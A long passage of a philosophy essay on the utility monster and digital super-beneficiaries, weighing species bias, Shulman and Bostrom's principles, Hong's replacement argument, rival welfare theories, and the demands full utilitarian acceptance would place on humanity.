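Several readers objected to the essay in its comments. One asked why the monster's utility should matter to anybody else. A utilitarian can answer that everyone's welfare matters equally, so the commenter is rejecting utilitarianism without showing that we treat animals and the monster consistently. The same commenter shared Hausman's doubt that we can compare welfare between individuals, especially very different ones. But without such comparisons, we can't say that a steak benefits us more than it harms the cow.

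Another commenter denied that people have always ignored animals. Some hunting cultures ask an animal's forgiveness for killing it, and the Catholic catechism says that it is contrary to human dignity to make animals suffer or die "needlessly". Goetz doubted some of the stories about hunters. Even if they are true, an apology does little for the deer, and few of us would feel better about the utility monster if it apologized to its victims.

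### Welfare, status and rights

Whether we are inconsistent depends on how we justify using animals. Suppose Ann says that she may eat beef because she gains more welfare from it than the cow loses. She has accepted the monster's reasoning and should let it eat her if it gains enough. She could also conclude that she was wrong about the beef. If her dinner gives her one more unit of welfare than beans would, and the cow loses five, her own principle already forbids it. Ann has to change something to be consistent, but she can change how she treats cows instead of offering herself to the monster.

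Ann might instead say that a unit of human welfare counts for more than a unit of a cow's welfare because humans have a higher moral status. That reasoning would favour a super-patient, a being with a still higher moral status, but not a being that is only a super-beneficiary, such as Nozick's monster.

Ann may also appeal to rights. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that because people are autonomous and rational, we must not kill or use them even when this would have the best results. If any being with enough rationality has this protection, we keep ours however intelligent the monster is. Kagan objects that the relevant capacities come in degrees, so it is hard to see why the protection should begin exactly at the human level. A cow may deserve some protection too. And if protection keeps growing with mental capacity above our level, ours might be weak compared with a superhuman being's.

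One such view is "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which Nozick considered without endorsing. On this view, we may sacrifice some animals whenever this produces more good overall, but humans have rights against such treatment. Some philosophers assume that most people agree. Kahane and Caviola tested this in ten studies with 4,662 participants.

In one study, 918 people considered an epidemic that would kill a hundred individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine by infecting ten healthy members of the same species, who would die. Participants rated the action from 1, absolutely wrong, to 7, absolutely right. The average was 2.85 when everyone involved was human and 4.85 when they were pigs, with pandas, dogs, squirrels and chimpanzees in between. The researchers also asked how many lives the vaccine would have to save to make the deaths right. For humans, 65 per cent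 said no number would be enough, compared with 25 to 39 per cent for the animals, depending on the species.

Most people therefore don't simply add up welfare when only animals are involved. They seem to give animals weaker versions of the protections they give humans. In another study, people were even slightly reluctant to destroy ten chairs or paintings to save a hundred. A further experiment measured people's aversion to harming the few separately from their desire to save the many. The aversion was much weaker for animals than for humans, while the desire was about the same.

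Most of us use animals because we place them lower in a hierarchy, and only partly because we think we gain more than they lose. This undermines the claim that we already follow the monster's rule. But if the hierarchy depends on mental capacities, we have to consider what a being far above us would be allowed to do to us. If it depends on being human, no alien or machine can rise above us, but we need to explain why being human matters so much.

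### Substrate and origin

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles for comparing humans with digital minds. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they also have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. Suppose a computer runs an exact simulation of Ann's brain, and the simulation has the same experiences as Ann. Under these principles, we can't give the simulation's pain less weight on the grounds that it is made of silicon or that an engineer made it.

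These principles rule out the crudest kind of human privilege. Shulman and Bostrom ask anyone who would still defend a special privilege for humans to consider earlier doctrines that people used to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. They ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Their principles still allow many differences in treatment. Digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and very different minds may need different things. A restriction is also easier to defend if we would accept it for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, governments would probably limit how many they made, so limiting how fast digital minds copy themselves need not be prejudice.

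We may also owe more to members of our own community than to strangers. Most states act on this when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might join our communities as advisers, administrators or factory workers. Someone who appeals to social ties may then owe more to a digital coworker than to a human stranger abroad.

Neither principle implies that we must feed the monster. An exact digital copy of Ann would have Ann's status, but the monster is not an exact copy of anybody. Even if the monster has the same status as we do, that doesn't require us to maximise total welfare. Someone who believes that nobody may be killed for another's benefit can give the monster this protection too, and would refuse to kill it even if its body contained a cure for eight billion people. This view may be wrong, but it doesn't discriminate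 against the monster.

### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams openly defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He argued that humans are important to us, and that we have to reason from a human outlook because we don't have another. He didn't claim that humans are important to the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. *The Speciesism Debate* summarises his position as the view that being human is itself morally relevant.

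Williams thought favoring humans differed from racism. Racists usually felt they needed some further claim, such as that the people they mistreated were stupid or dangerous. But "there is a human being in there" is a good reason to run into a burning building, without any further claim about the person's intelligence.

Williams also imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who take over the Earth and conclude, after careful thought, that it would be best to remove us. Some humans might find the aliens' argument convincing and want to help. Williams thought the question left to ask those humans would be which side they were on. The case resembles the utility monster's, and it shows his view at its most attractive, since we don't usually expect people to help those who would kill them just because the killers' calculations are correct.

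Peter Singer, who made the comparison between speciesism and racism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), replied that people ask the same question in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, where it makes anyone with doubts look like a traitor. A segregationist could have asked it of a white neighbour who supported civil rights. Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, so we should ask whether the aliens are right before deciding whom to support.

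I think Singer is right that taking sides can't settle whether the other side has a just complaint. Williams can still explain why we would resist the monster, but if humans may put humans first, the monster's relatives may equally put the monster first. Many people accept this symmetry. In another of the *Humans first* studies, 55.8 per cent of participants thought that a human rescuer should save a human before an equally intelligent Atlan, and 40.1 per cent thought that an Atlan rescuer should save the Atlan. The gap suggests that some people also consider humans more valuable regardless of who is choosing, which Williams did not need to claim.

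Loyalty of this kind, like Harris's decision to buy his daughter a birthday present, is consistent with the value claim. It is also a better justification for keeping what we need to live than for taking everything that nobody owns. If we already have plenty and find more food, "we are human" seems a poor reason to leave a much needier stranger with none of it.

### A human monster

We can check whether species bias is the main source of the objection by making the monster human. Suppose Ben grew up in the same town as the other hundred people, and a rare brain condition gives him as much welfare from resources as the monster gets. He asks his neighbours to give up the food they need to live. I expect most people would still think his neighbours may refuse, and many would think nobody may force them. Neither species bias nor Williams's loyalty to humans can explain these judgments, since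 Ben is as human as his neighbours.

None of the experiments described above runs this test. They vary species, mental capacity and the number of lives at stake, but not how much welfare one individual gets from a resource. The vaccine study comes close. In one version all the victims and beneficiaries were human, so the 65 per cent who wouldn't kill ten humans to save any number of others were not favouring humans over another species. It would be surprising if these people refused to kill ten humans to save a million but agreed to do it to make Ben extremely happy.

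Many people also reject the sacrifice when species bias favours it. In the last of the *Humans first* studies, some participants chose between helping a human and helping an Atlan, and 63.3 per cent chose the human. Others decided whether to harm an Atlan if this was the only way to help a human, and only 35.1 per cent were willing. Harming one individual to help one other need not increase total welfare, so a utilitarian might refuse as well. But the difference between the two results shows that people's reluctance to harm one individual for another extends beyond humans.

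Species bias seems to matter more for the allocation claim. In the study with enhanced minds, 28.9 per cent of participants gave the medicine to a more capable chimpanzee instead of a less capable human, while 51.4 per cent gave it to the more capable patient when both were human. Greater mental capacity is not the same as a greater gain in welfare, but the comparison suggests that a non-human monster would get a smaller share of unowned resources than a human with an equally good claim. Correcting for the bias would probably increase its share. But nearly half the participants thought it equally right to save either human, so many people would still not give Ben priority.

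Researchers could test for species bias directly by varying the species of the monster and of its victims independently, stating how much each side gains or loses, and asking separately about owned and unowned resources. If species bias is the main source of the objection, participants should object strongly when an alien monster starves humans and hardly at all when a human monster starves aliens.

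The most useful version of the case would involve only aliens. People can form groups around differences much smaller than species, and Caviola and Greene note that people favour their own group even when its members share only a preference for one colour. Ben's neighbours, and readers who sympathise with them, might therefore see him as an outsider because of his condition. Most of us have no such loyalties among aliens. When a human rescuer had to choose between members of two alien species, 95.2 per cent of participants in *Humans first* said the rescuer should flip a coin. If people still objected to starving a hundred Atlans for the sake of one very happy Atlan, the monster's defenders would need an explanation other than human bias.

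## The argument that rival theories must also give way

Someone who corrects for species bias and still objects to the monster's claims needs a theory of value that supports the objection. Some defenders of the monster doubt that such a theory can be found. If nearly every plausible theory supports much of what the monster claims, then the monster is no reason to prefer those theories to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom come close to this argument when they write that "most reasonable views" are susceptible to the utility monster challenge to some degree. They argue that even if nobody's rights are violated, utility monsters could have stronger claims than ours to state aid and scarce natural resources, which would leave less for us.

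This defence is only as strong as its claim that rival theories must also give way. They do so quite readily for large numbers of very happy beings, but several give way much less to Nozick's single monster.

### Ten beings for one human

The philosopher Frank Hong (2024) assumes in *Group prioritarianism* that it would be wrong to sacrifice humanity to the utility monster. He surveys the rival theories for one that explains why in terms of welfare alone, and finds that almost every existing theory fails.

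Hong supposes that the resources needed for one happy human life could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. According to his principle of Beneficent Replacement, a population that contains a happy human is worse than an otherwise identical population with ten such beings in the human's place.

Suppose that in some future all the universe's resources support 100 humans, who are then replaced one at a time, each by ten super-beneficiaries. The first replacement leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, and the second leaves 98 humans and twenty super-beneficiaries. After a hundred replacements there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each population is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, the population without humans is the best in the sequence.

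A totalist has to accept every step. If a happy human has one unit of welfare, each step removes one unit and adds 1,000. The total rises from 100 to 100,000, the same amount Nozick's monster gets in the world of a hundred people. Averagists, who rank outcomes by average welfare, also have to accept every step, because the average rises from 1 to about 10 after the first replacement and reaches 100 after the last.

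Prioritarians can face the same conclusion, even though they give less weight to gains that go to the very well off. Suppose they take the square root of each individual's welfare before adding. A human then contributes √1 = 1 and ten super-beneficiaries contribute 10 × √100 = 100, so each step still adds 99. Hong also considers a prioritarian who gives no weight to welfare above the best human level. If that level is one unit, ten super-beneficiaries count for 10 and the human for 1, so the replacement is still an improvement.

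On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some level *c*, and a life below *c* makes the world worse. The human contributes 1 − *c*, and the ten super-beneficiaries contribute 10(100 − *c*). The replacement is better whenever *c* is below 111. A defender of humanity could set *c* higher, but then every human life in the example would make the world much worse, and, as Hong points out, someone who held this view should favour extinction.

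### People who would never exist

Hong finds that only person-affecting views resist the argument. These views put more weight on making people happy than on creating happy people. On a strong view of this kind, one world can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. Hong assumes that we can't compare how well off someone is in a world where they exist with how well off they are in a world where they don't. The ten super-beneficiaries therefore gain nothing by coming into existence, and the human who would have lived instead loses nothing by never being born, so no step makes the world better.

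One might expect the two worlds to be equally good, but Hong shows that they can't be. Call one of the ten new beings Siri, and compare three worlds:

- A has 100 humans.
- B has 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, including Siri.
- B+ is the same as B except that Siri has 100 times as much welfare.

B+ is better than B, because it is better for Siri and worse for nobody. If A and B were equally good, B+ would also be better than A. But Siri doesn't exist in A, and B+ is no better than A for anyone who exists in A. The strong view therefore has to treat A and B as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

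This incomparability extends well beyond super-beneficiaries. Suppose that if we conserve the environment, everyone alive today and everyone in the future will have 100 units of welfare. If we exploit it, everyone alive today will have 110 units, but different future people will exist, with only 50 each. Exploiting is worse for nobody, because the people with 50 units would not have existed if we had conserved. The strong view therefore implies that exploiting is not worse, which most people find hard to believe. Shulman and Bostrom reject strict person-affecting views for a similar reason, since these views seem to imply that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

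In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers replies that this argument doesn't refute everyone who thinks creating happy people is neutral. One can hold that view without believing that an action is good only if it benefits some particular person. For example, someone might think it matters how well future people live, whoever they are, but not how many of them there are.

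However, this milder position may not save humanity. The philosopher Ralf Bader holds a related view on which we can compare populations only if they are the same size. On this view, we can't compare one human with ten super-beneficiaries, but we can compare one human with one super-beneficiary, who has 100 times as much welfare. A hundred such exchanges would again leave no humans.

On weak person-affecting views, benefits to particular people are one consideration among several. Supporters of these views can prefer conservation because it leads to more total and average welfare. But total and average welfare also favour Beneficent Replacement, so weak views don't rule it out. How far their supporters must accept replacement depends on how much weight they give to total welfare.

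Even the strong view gives limited help. It implies that the world without humans is not better, but not that it is worse. It also firmly protects only people who are already alive or will exist either way. If we kill Ann to make room for ten new beings, she is worse off and nobody is better off, so the strong view condemns this. But once a monster exists, refusing to feed it is worse for the monster. Shulman and Bostrom say that the complications about person-affecting principles then no longer arise.

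### One monster or a thousand

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which other beings could outweigh us. They define a super-beneficiary as a single individual that uses resources unusually efficiently, but the first route to super-beneficiaries they list is the ease of copying digital minds, which could soon outnumber us. A trillion digital minds may have more total welfare than humans do, but that doesn't show that any one of them uses resources more efficiently than a human does. Mathers allows that the mistake may be little more than putting the passage in the wrong part of the paper.

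Digital minds could turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans if they needed less energy to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. If a month of life is equally good for each of them, a digital mind gets 120 times as much welfare from each unit of energy as a human does. Even a single digital mind would then count as a super-beneficiary.

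Whether there is one monster or many affects the whole comparison with rival theories. Hong's ten beings are happier and more numerous than the human they replace, whereas Nozick's monster is alone. The table compares the two cases. In both, total welfare rises from 100 to 100,000.

| How we measure value | One monster takes everything from the hundred | 1,000 super-beneficiaries live instead of the hundred |
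|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 → 100,000 | 100 → 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 0.99 → 990 | 1 → 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 100 → 316 | 100 → 10,000 |
| Sum of 1 − *e*^(−*w*) | 63 → 1 | 63 → 1,000 |

The last row uses the formula from the discussion of Harsanyi, which caps each person's contribution at 1, however high their welfare. A prioritarian who uses this formula will reject the claims of a lone monster but accept those of a thousand. Stroppa defends a theory of this kind, which he calls asymptotic prioritarianism, to avoid the conclusion that a single sufficiently happy individual is better than any population. He shows that total, average, critical-level and person-affecting views all lead to that conclusion if welfare has no upper limit.

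Stroppa's ceiling implies that some people are so well off that no further gain to them, however large, could outweigh 100 units of welfare for someone badly off. He considers this less bad than letting one being outweigh everybody. Prioritarians who reject a ceiling face a similar result. Anyone who takes priority for the worse off seriously should prefer giving 100 units to someone badly off to giving 101 to someone far better off. By the same reasoning, 101 units for that second person are better than about 102 for someone far better off still. After enough steps, 100 units for the first person are better than a million for someone near the top. Stroppa finds this troubling but thinks other prioritarians already have to accept it.

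The square-root prioritarian also concedes less than the table suggests. They think the monster's world is better than the people's, but they prefer to both a division that gives the monster *k* times as much as each person. With a hundred people and *k* at 1,000, the monster receives about 91 of the 100 units. With eight billion people and the same *k*, it receives about one part in eight million. If *k* is only 1.01, the monster gets 1% more than each person.

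In these cases Nozick's objection counts against total utilitarianism in particular. A square-root prioritarian would never starve a hundred people for a gain of one per cent, or leave eight billion people with nothing for the sake of one being, so the total utilitarian can't defend those verdicts by saying that this rival shares them.

Prioritarians have more trouble with large numbers of beings than with a single monster. Under the square-root formula, the same 100,000 units of welfare would be worth even more, 100,000, if 100,000 beings had one unit each. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* discusses the complaint that prioritarians must therefore favour spreading welfare thinly over many lives, even when fewer people could each have been better off. Prioritarians who can largely resist the monster's claims may still have to give way to those of a great many digital minds,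 even if none of them is especially happy.

### Comparing claims one at a time

Other critics of utilitarianism reject moral aggregation altogether. Gustafsson (2021) defines this as justifying a moral judgement partly by a comparison in which at least one side combines the claims or welfare of several individuals. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing individuals' claims in pairs instead. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. To rescue him at once, we would have to interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. No single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are.

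This method favors the monster if the strength of a claim is the amount of welfare at stake, even though the method seems well suited to resisting a theory that sacrifices people for a larger sum. The monster is then in Jones's position, and we are in the position of the viewers. The monster would lose 100,000 units if we refused it, while each of the hundred people would lose one if we granted its claim. The monster therefore has the stronger claim in every pair, and a defender can justify giving it everything without adding different people's welfare together.

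Refusing to add people's interests together can even help a monster that a utilitarian would reject. A utilitarian would refuse the king at a banquet, who gains only 10 units while the hundred people lose 1 unit each. But if claims are compared one at a time, his claim to 10 units is stronger than any one person's claim to 1. The people can defeat him only by combining their claims. Someone who refuses to combine interests therefore can't make the objection that Chappell considers distinctive of the monster, that one individual outweighs everyone else combined.

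Mann's *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* describes a compromise called the Relevance View, on which weaker claims can add up to outweigh a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. For example, enough people who would each lose a limb can outweigh one person who would die, but no number of people with liver spots can. This view might protect the hundred people from the king, if a claim to one unit is close enough to a claim to ten. It wouldn't protect them from Nozick's monster, because measured by welfare alone, losing everything they have is far smaller compared with the monster's loss than liver spots are compared with death.

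Supporters of Nagel and Scanlon can answer that the size of a gain doesn't settle how strong a claim is. Nagel gives priority to the most urgent claims, and a person who will starve seems to have a more urgent claim than a happy being that could become still happier. If so, each of the hundred people has a claim that outweighs the monster's on its own. This is a good answer, but it relies on the people being badly off, not on the refusal to add claims together. It also doesn't work against Chappell's monster in agony, which is worse off than anyone else and stands to gain more.

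Including people's starting points in the strength of their claims is also complicated. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, criticised Scanlon's restriction to what a principle implies for single individuals, partly because it handles cases badly where people start at unequal levels. A supporter of pairwise comparison who revises the method to fix this must say how much weight urgency has relative to the size of a gain. If urgency has limited weight, a large enough gain will still outweigh it.

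### Everyone who has already lived

Averagists accept Beneficent Replacement, but they can refuse other trades that totalism favors. Suppose we can have either 100 humans with one unit of welfare each or 100,000 digital minds with 0.9 units each. The digital minds have more total welfare, 90,000 units compared with 100, but the humans have the higher average.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this resistance depends on ignoring everyone else. Our choices leave unchanged a large background population, including everyone who has already died. Suppose it contains *N* individuals with average welfare *c*, and that our choice produces *n* more with total welfare *T*. The overall average is

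(*T* + *cN*) / (*n* + *N*) = *c* + (*T* − *cn*) / (*n* + *N*).

When *N* is enormous, *n* + *N* is nearly the same whatever we choose, so the outcome with the highest average is the one with the largest value of *T* − *cn*. A critical-level view whose critical level is *c* ranks outcomes by exactly this value. In the example, twelve background lives with zero welfare are enough to give the digital minds the higher average, because they lower the humans' average to 0.893 while the digital minds' average stays at almost 0.9.

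Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the actual background population is vastly larger. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any given time since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and each lived for ten years, there have been about 660 quadrillion of them. If we weight each mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is still equivalent to about 23 trillion humans. An averagist could count only individuals whom our actions can still affect, but would then have to give up the aim of making the world as a whole better. Averagists at different times could also work against each other even when they agreed about all the facts.

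Many egalitarian views also resemble prioritarianism when the background population is large. One such view subtracts a penalty from total welfare, based on the average welfare gap between pairs of individuals and with a strength α between 0 and ½. With a large background population, an extra unit of welfare adds 1 − 2α if it goes to someone better off than everyone in the background, and 1 + 2α if it goes to someone worse off than everyone in it. If α is ¼, a unit of resources that would give the monster 1,000 units of welfare, or the poorest person one unit, adds 500 to the value of the world if it goes to the monster and 1.5 if it goes to the poorest person. An egalitarian of this kind would favour the poorest person only if α were above about 0.499.

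Rank-discounted views can reject the monster's claims. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber rank everyone from worst off to best off, then multiply each individual's welfare by a weight that shrinks with each step up the ranking. If each weight is 0.99 times the one before, a monster with 10,000 people below it has less than 1/10⁴³ of the worst-off person's weight, so it would get practically nothing. But on this view, adding wonderful lives to the world can make it worse just because enough slightly better lives already exist, which Tarsney and Thomas write "seems crazy to us".

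Their result about averages doesn't make averagists always agree with totalists, because the critical level, *c*, depends on the background population. If that population consists mostly of small animals with short lives, *c* may be slightly below zero, and an averagist will rank outcomes much as a totalist does. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations whose members have 200 units of welfare each, *c* is about 200. An averagist would then oppose Hong's replacement, because ten super-beneficiaries would lower the overall average more than one human would. Tarsney and Thomas think we know far too little to rule this out.

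### What shared trouble proves

Even if every known theory implied that the monster should get what it wants, someone who was sure that it should get nothing could conclude that all of those theories are false and that we need a better one. Hong and Stroppa respond in this way. Stroppa puts a ceiling on what one individual can contribute, and Hong proposes a new theory, group prioritarianism, which gives diminishing weight to the welfare of a whole group.

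Agreement between theories can still be evidence. If five people add up a bill separately and get the same answer, they are probably right. But most of the theories Hong surveys assume that we can make the world better by replacing good lives with better ones, which leads directly to Beneficent Replacement. Totalists, averagists and prioritarians disagree about how to measure the improvement. A critic who thinks human lives aren't replaceable in this way will say that the theories agree because they share this assumption.

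The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Hong cites this view as a possible reason not to replace humanity. Someone who agrees with Cohen could grant that the world of super-beneficiaries is better and still think we have good reason to keep ours.

Hong sets such reasons aside because he assumes consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the results are. Someone who rejects consequentialism can accept a theory such as prioritarianism as only a ranking of outcomes. Philosophers usually understand it this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). A prioritarian who also believes in side constraints can therefore accept the value claim and still refuse to take a single unit from Ann. Like Harsanyi's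 argument, the argument from rival theories establishes the sacrifice claim only if we also have a duty to produce the best outcome.

Rights give people a weaker claim to a share of what nobody owns, because giving it all to the monster takes nothing from anybody. In this case Shulman and Bostrom are right that the monster's claim can have force even for people who aren't utilitarians. Mathers adds that theories based on rights or agreement may require us to give more than philosophers usually assume, and mentions an argument that contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's, is as demanding as utilitarianism. But he guesses that even a demanding contractualist would not give everything to super-beneficiaries, since they are unlikely to die or suffer badly without our help.

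## What full acceptance would require of humanity

Unlike Mathers's contractualist, a total utilitarian has no reason to withhold anything from super-beneficiaries. Nobody has to give anything up while the monster is imaginary, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that mature technology would make such beings feasible. If people build them, anyone who has granted all four of the monster's claims will have to act on those claims.

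### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Software is cheap to copy, so a few minds could soon become billions. Each might cost much less to keep alive than a human, and might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Designers could leave out boredom and most pain, which evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and might even create pleasures as intense as our worst torments. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a digital mind could have desires much stronger than ours, or desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as the desire that a certain red button be pressed at least once. If welfare consists of having certain goods, it could have deeper friendships or greater achievements than any human. Finally, the human brain is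 probably not the ideal size for producing welfare, so minds much larger or smaller than ours may produce it more efficiently.

Some of these routes matter only on certain theories of welfare, and stronger desires are especially hard to establish because there is no agreed scale for comparing desires between individuals. Shulman and Bostrom think that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. But they would all fail if welfare requires consciousness and no computer can be conscious, because even a machine that runs a million times faster than a brain would then have no welfare. The list therefore mainly shows that if machines can have welfare at all, some could probably have as much as we do with far fewer resources.

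### What Ann may keep

Digital minds' low resource needs alone would lead to severe demands on humanity. At the ratio of 120 in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, the energy Ann uses could sustain 120 digital minds for as long as it sustains her. If she has 40 years left, she will use energy that could have supported 4,800 years of digital life.

None of these minds has to be happier than Ann. If a month of digital life were only a fiftieth as good as a month of hers, 120 such months would still be worth 2.4 of hers. Giving Ann the energy does more good only if a digital month is worth less than 1/120 of a human one. The figures are illustrative, but the result would be the same at any ratio above one.

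If Ann accepts the sacrifice claim, she has to do more than give away her savings. She shouldn't have a child, who would also use the energy of 120 digital minds, and she should go on eating only if her work makes up for the energy she uses. Suppose she maintains a power station, and 500 digital minds would have no energy without her. Keeping her alive uses the energy of only 120, so it is better to keep her. If a robot could do her job with the energy that sustains ten, though, replacing Ann would end one human life and free enough energy for 110 more minds. A total utilitarian would then replace her, even though she still does useful work.

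Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simple utilitarianism, assuming perfect compliance, would require humans to hand over everything and die out once they stopped being useful. Even useful humans would have to die out if something more useful could run on the energy that sustains them.

Perfect compliance means that everyone does what the theory requires. Real people would hide food and fight for it, and a war might destroy the machines too. A utilitarian who expected this could reasonably settle for less, perhaps the 99.99 per cent of resources that super-beneficiaries get under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But if the super-beneficiaries could take the remaining 0.01 per cent without a fight, total utilitarianism would again favour letting them have it.

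### A basic income for everyone

States could face unaffordable claims from digital minds even if they never adopted utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, which people often propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, their numbers could exhaust the budget.

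Suppose a state of a hundred people divides 200 units equally each month, so each person gets two and needs one to survive. Then a digital mind arrives that needs 1/120 of a unit a month, and the digital population doubles every month. After seven months there are 128 digital minds, and each recipient gets about 0.88 units. That is too little for a person to live on, but about 105 times what a digital mind needs.

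At this point the state could still keep everyone alive. The people need 100 units in total and the digital minds need about one, so paying everyone what they need would use only half the budget. This works until there are 12,000 digital minds. If they keep doubling at the same rate, they will pass that number seven months later, and the state must then either stop the copying or let someone die.

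Shulman and Bostrom also consider a rule that sends payments wherever they do the most good. Under this rule, the state would stop supporting people long before it ran out of money, because the money that keeps one person alive for a month could keep 120 digital minds alive instead. Total utilitarianism recommends this rule as long as there are more digital minds to support or the state can create them.

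The public budget might grow if the digital minds worked and paid taxes. But if anyone can make more of them, Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push wages down towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, which may be too little for a human to live on. The state could limit copying, which they think may be justified, though a similar limit on human births would violate reproductive freedom.

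### Votes for a digital majority

Equal voting rights would have a similar effect. In a country with 200 million human voters, slightly more than 200 million digital voters could decide every election, including those that determined how property was distributed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Derek Shiller, 2026) projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050. Shiller considers the totals hard to predict, and his plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. He also counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, so his figures don't measure how many would have any welfare.

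In Shiller's median projection, most of these systems are personable consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Their makers would have great influence over what they believed. The median estimate among experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad was that companies would produce 65 per cent of digital minds. Giving each digital mind a vote might therefore transfer power from human voters to a few firms rather than to the digital minds themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could copy themselves, the law might make them share their voting power with their copies.

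Full acceptance doesn't directly require giving digital minds the vote, since a total utilitarian values votes only for their results. If a human majority would keep resources that digital minds could use better, a total utilitarian has reason to support letting digital minds vote. But if their votes would merely enrich their manufacturers, a total utilitarian would oppose it.

### What developers would have to build

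A developer who accepted the creation claim would have to find the design that produces the most welfare from each unit of resources, which might look nothing like Nozick's monster. Suppose doubling a mind's hardware raises its welfare by only half. If a small mind has one unit of welfare, two small minds have two units, while one large mind with the same total hardware has 1.5. If this continued at every size, the best use of resources would be an enormous number of tiny minds. If doubling the hardware tripled a mind's welfare, the developer should build a few very large minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a surprising coincidence if minds of human size were best.

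The first super-beneficiaries would also have little security. If a newer model got 1,000 units of welfare from resources that gave an older one 120, the older one would have to give way for the same reason humans did. Shulman and Bostrom observe that commercial pressure could have a similar effect by leading owners to frequently delete obsolete minds and free hardware for better ones. These minds might have very short lives despite being able to live for centuries. If dying early is bad in itself, beyond the loss of future welfare, a total utilitarian has some reason to let the older minds live. That reason would apply to humans too, but a large enough gain in efficiency would outweigh it.

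A mind with an easily satisfied desire, such as for someone to press a red button, needs nothing more from us once that desire is met. But a total utilitarian who thinks that satisfying any desire adds to welfare would want to build as many of these minds as possible. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable desires, such as the desire to count every blade of grass on a lawn, and might exclude this one too.

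### Machines that may feel nothing

Before giving its food to a machine, humanity would want to know whether the machine has any welfare. Shiller favours building such beings, but in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created an artificial mind. He is still optimistic because we attribute experiences to animals when similar processes make them behave as we do, and we could judge machines the same way.

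People can build machines to imitate the behaviour that would count as evidence of experience. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected only a minority of AI systems without experience to claim consistently that they had it, and only a minority of digital minds to deny consistently that they did. But if even one per cent of a billion unfeeling systems claimed to be conscious, there would be ten million false claimants. Owners who received the resources meant for these systems might have little reason to correct the claims.

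Some theories of welfare don't require consciousness. On these theories, a machine without feelings might still benefit from achieving its goals, so proof that it feels nothing would not settle whether it has a claim. The experts gave a median probability of 10 per cent that a computer system incapable of experience could have welfare.

A machine could also have a bad life. Most experts asked about the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one expected it to be roughly neutral or positive, but 20 per cent expected it to be negative. Developers might train systems to be useful without caring whether they were happy, and the training itself might hurt them. If a machine's life is worse than nothing, giving it energy to live longer makes the world worse. A total utilitarian would have to check that a machine's life was worth living before sending it any resources.

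Checking whether digital minds really have good lives would take time, but a utilitarian has reason to wait because letting humanity perish is irreversible. If a digital civilisation could last a million years, waiting a century would take up only 0.01 per cent of its lifespan. If we currently have a 50 per cent chance of building minds that really have good lives, the delay would be worth it even if a century of research raised that chance to just 50.01 per cent. In the meantime, humans would be useful as the only beings known to be capable of doing this research. But this argument only postpones the sacrifice, and it weakens as the remaining doubts shrink or become harder to resolve.

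### A one in a thousand chance

A utilitarian might also give resources to a machine without proof that it has welfare. Suppose one unit of resources would certainly give Ann one unit of welfare. The same unit would give a machine 1,000 units if it has welfare, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the machine has welfare, its expected gain is 1,000*p*, which exceeds Ann's gain whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,000.

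The threshold is the same for the hundred people and their 100 units of resources. If *p* is 1 in 500, the expected total welfare is 200 if the machine takes everything and 100 if the people keep their resources. A utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would let the people die, even though there is a 99.8 per cent chance that they would die for nothing.

Many people think this is reckless. An insurer's losses and gains roughly average out over thousands of separate bets, but humanity could make this bet only once. The threshold is also 1/*k*, so larger claims need less evidence. If someone claims that their machine is a million times as efficient as Ann, a probability of just over one in a million is enough. Larger claims may be less likely to be true, but to offset this effect, the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the claimed efficiency rises, which is hard to show.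 We also cannot reliably tell whether the chance that a machine feels something is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000, and the verdict depends on which it is.

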